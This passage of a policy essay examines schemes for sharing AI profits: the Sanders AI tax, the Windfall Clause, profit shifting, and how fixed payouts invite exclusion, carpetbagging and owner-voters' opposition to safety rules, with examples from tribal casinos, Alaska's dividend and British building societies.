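The Sanders tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, according to the bill text that Sen. Bernie Sanders published. If a company worth $4 billion had $199 million in AI receipts, another $2 million in AI sales would cost its owners half the company, or $2 billion. They would do better to turn customers away or delay invoices until January. The bill does prevent companies from reducing what they owe by buying back their own shares. Companies that also do other business would have to separate out their AI business, so they would try to keep their most valuable assets out of it.

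The Windfall Clause avoids this cliff. It is a promise by AI companies, made before they have extraordinary profits, to give part of them away if they ever arrive. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, set out preliminary rates, and O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) published a longer report under the same title. The rates depend on a company's profits as a share of everything the world produces in a year:

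| Part of the company's profits | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profits within its band, so the company always keeps at least half of any extra dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion. If the world then has ten billion people, that is about $49 each.

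These bands still reward a company for splitting up. Two companies with profits of $2.5 trillion each would both stay below 1% of world output and would owe about $45 billion together, which is $443 billion less than a single company with the same total profits would owe. If nineteen companies shared those profits equally, they would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting, and think careful drafting could solve some of the problem. The clause would have to combine the profits of all companies with the same owners, including any that the owners created after signing.

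Companies might also regret the promise as the profits came closer. Signing early is cheap. If the company in the example had a 1% chance of reaching such profits, the promise would cost it about $650 million in today's terms, by the paper's estimate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) modeled competing developers and found that firms rarely wanted to withdraw their support, even after learning how capable their rivals were. This model is the only evidence, because no company has ever faced a bill of $488 billion under such a promise.

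Companies can also avoid one country's tax on profits by reporting them in another. If a country takes 20% of AI profits above $5 billion, a company that earns $10 billion there owes $1 billion. But if the company sells its model to a subsidiary in a tax haven and then pays the subsidiary $6 billion a year to use it, its local profit falls to $4 billion and it owes nothing.

Time called this method common and reported that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion into tax havens in 2022. Even extractive companies shift profits, though a copper mine is much harder to move than an AI model. In *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2026) used records of large multinationals to show that when commodity prices jump, part of the extra profit goes to low-tax countries.

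Shares in the parent company deal with profit shifting better than a tax on profits does, since whoever owns 5% of the parent also owns 5% of its subsidiary in a tax haven. A tax on sales to local customers is also harder to avoid than one on profits, because the customers stay where they are, but it also takes money from companies that are making losses.

### Dividing a fixed pot

Suppose 1,000 people share $100 million a year equally, so that each gets $100,000. If they expel 200 of their number, the remaining 800 get $125,000 each. In general, if n people share a pot P and m of them leave, everyone who stays gains

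mP / (n(n − m))

If 800 members of a profit-sharing group expel the other 200, the 800 gain because fewer people split the money, even if the 200 did nothing wrong and the pot does not grow. Longshoremen who divide container royalties also get larger shares when fewer people qualify.

Some Native American tribes divide casino profits among their members in this way. A 1988 federal law lets them do this if the Interior Department approves their plans. Tribes decide who is a member, and a 1978 Supreme Court ruling largely prevents people from challenging those decisions in federal court. The Pechanga Band in southern California removed about 200 adults from its rolls in 2004 and 2006, when each member was receiving more than $100,000 a year. Its leaders denied that money was the reason and said those removed did not meet the tribe's ancestry rules.

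The timing and the sums suggest a financial motive but don't prove one. The Nooksack tribe in Washington State tried to remove about 300 people although it paid its members little from gambling, and many tribes with large payments have expelled nobody. Family rivalries and struggles for control of the tribal government can start a dispute without any casino, but a large equal payment to each member raises what each side stands to gain or lose.

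The gain from excluding people shrinks as the group grows. Excluding 20 million immigrants from the Sanders fund would add only about $64 a year to everyone else's payment. People may still try to exclude others for small sums. Alaska, which pays its residents a dividend from oil money, passed a law in 1980 that would have paid $50 for each year of residence since statehood in 1959. A newcomer would have received $50 and the longest-standing residents $1,050. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1982, and Alaska has paid everyone who qualifies the same amount since.

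A scheme could remove dismissed workers' motive to exclude each other by promising each person a fixed sum instead of a fraction of a pot. If the insurer owes shares worth $60,000 to every claims processor it replaces, no processor gains by arguing that a colleague doesn't qualify. The insurer does gain from that argument, but it would make it anyway.

### Rushing in before the payout

Outsiders can also join a group to get a share of its money. British building societies are savings and mortgage institutions owned by their customers. In the 1990s several of the largest became banks and gave their members free shares. In 1997 Alliance & Leicester gave each qualifying member 250 shares, worth more than £1,300, regardless of how much they had saved.

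Savers responded by opening accounts at the societies that had not yet converted, and newspapers called these savers carpetbaggers. Suppose a society has a million members and £1 billion to distribute, or £1,000 each. If 250,000 outsiders each open an account with £100, every member's share falls to £800, and £200 million passes from the old members to the new ones. The new members can also vote, and they joined to vote for conversion.

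From November 1997 Nationwide, the largest remaining society, required new members to sign over any windfall from conversion to charity, and other societies adopted similar rules. This removed the windfall as a reason to join, while still allowing outsiders to join for the interest rate. Giving the money to charity was better than sharing it among existing members, which would have given them even more reason to vote for conversion. Existing members could still keep their own windfalls, and in 1998 Nationwide's members only narrowly rejected conversion.

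If a company announced shares for everyone in its claims department, employees from other departments would try to transfer in. A cut-off date that falls before the announcement would prevent this. The charity rule is more useful when a group has to keep admitting people, as a country does, but it would deny newcomers any protection if they later lost their jobs. Alaska compromises by requiring people to live there for a full calendar year before they qualify.

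People who kept their building society shares also risked losing their value. Northern Rock converted in 1997 and failed ten years later. The government nationalised it in 2008, and its shareholders got nothing.

### Owners who vote on the rules

People who receive a share of AI profits have a reason to oppose rules that reduce those profits. If a safety law cut the value of AI companies by 10%, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion and each person's dividend would fall by about $103 a year. A claims processor would still favour the law if it delayed the loss of her job by a year and saved her $20,000, but her retired neighbour, who has no job to lose, might not.

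The government would have a more concentrated interest than individual citizens would. In mid-2026 OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. That is $125 per American, and a 5% annual payout would give each about $6, too little to sway many voters. But the officials managing the stake would work for the same government that regulates OpenAI, a conflict Abdullahi (2026) raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The commentary *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the incentives "perverse" and describes the sum as either hype or far too small for the damage.

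Sanders sees ownership as a way to control the companies, and the public's half of the shares would carry votes. A government that owned half of every large AI company could slow them all at once without fearing that one would take the others' customers, but it would also lose the most money by doing so.

Alaska has the longest record of how such payments affect voters. Its Permanent Fund dates from 1976, held more than $91 billion in May 2026, and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans have defended the dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. After Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend in 2016 to save money, the next governor won office by promising to restore it.

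It is less clear that the dividend made Alaskans defend oil companies. In 2014 about 53% of voters chose to keep a law that had cut oil taxes, and in 2020 about 58% rejected a tax increase on the largest oilfields. But the industry far outspent its opponents both times, and many Alaskans depend on oil for their jobs and for public services without a state income tax. The dividend barely depends on any one year's oil profits, because the fund invests around the world. If looser rules brought in an extra $100 million in royalties, at least $25 million would go into the fund, and a 5% payout on that $25 million would give each recipient about $2 a year.

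A public AI fund could copy this by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of assets. Voters would then have little reason to protect any one company, and a failure in the AI industry would cost them less. But they would give up some of the insurance, since AI shares might rise most in the years when AI was taking the most jobs.

### A payment with no displacement to fake

Paying everyone a share of AI profits removes most opportunities for abuse. The claims processor gets the same $1,030 whether she keeps her job, resigns or loses it. She has no reason to ask for a layoff, her employer doesn't have to certify that AI caused one, and a new employer can't underpay her and rely on the scheme to make up the difference. People can still invent recipients or falsely claim to live in the country, but officials can check identity and residence more easily than they can establish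 why an insurer closed a department.

She also keeps everything she earns. Marinescu and the economist Damon Jones found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Larger payments could have larger effects. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that people in American basic-income trials had worked less. He estimated that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, more than ten times what the Sanders fund would pay out.

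The drawback of this simplicity is that most of the money goes to people who have lost nothing. Suppose AI has displaced 1% of Americans, or 3.4 million people. The $350 billion that gives everyone about $1,030 would give each displaced person about $103,000. That would more than replace the claims processor's salary, but it would also tempt many people to fake a dismissal. If AI had displaced 30% of Americans, the same money would give each of them about $3,400.
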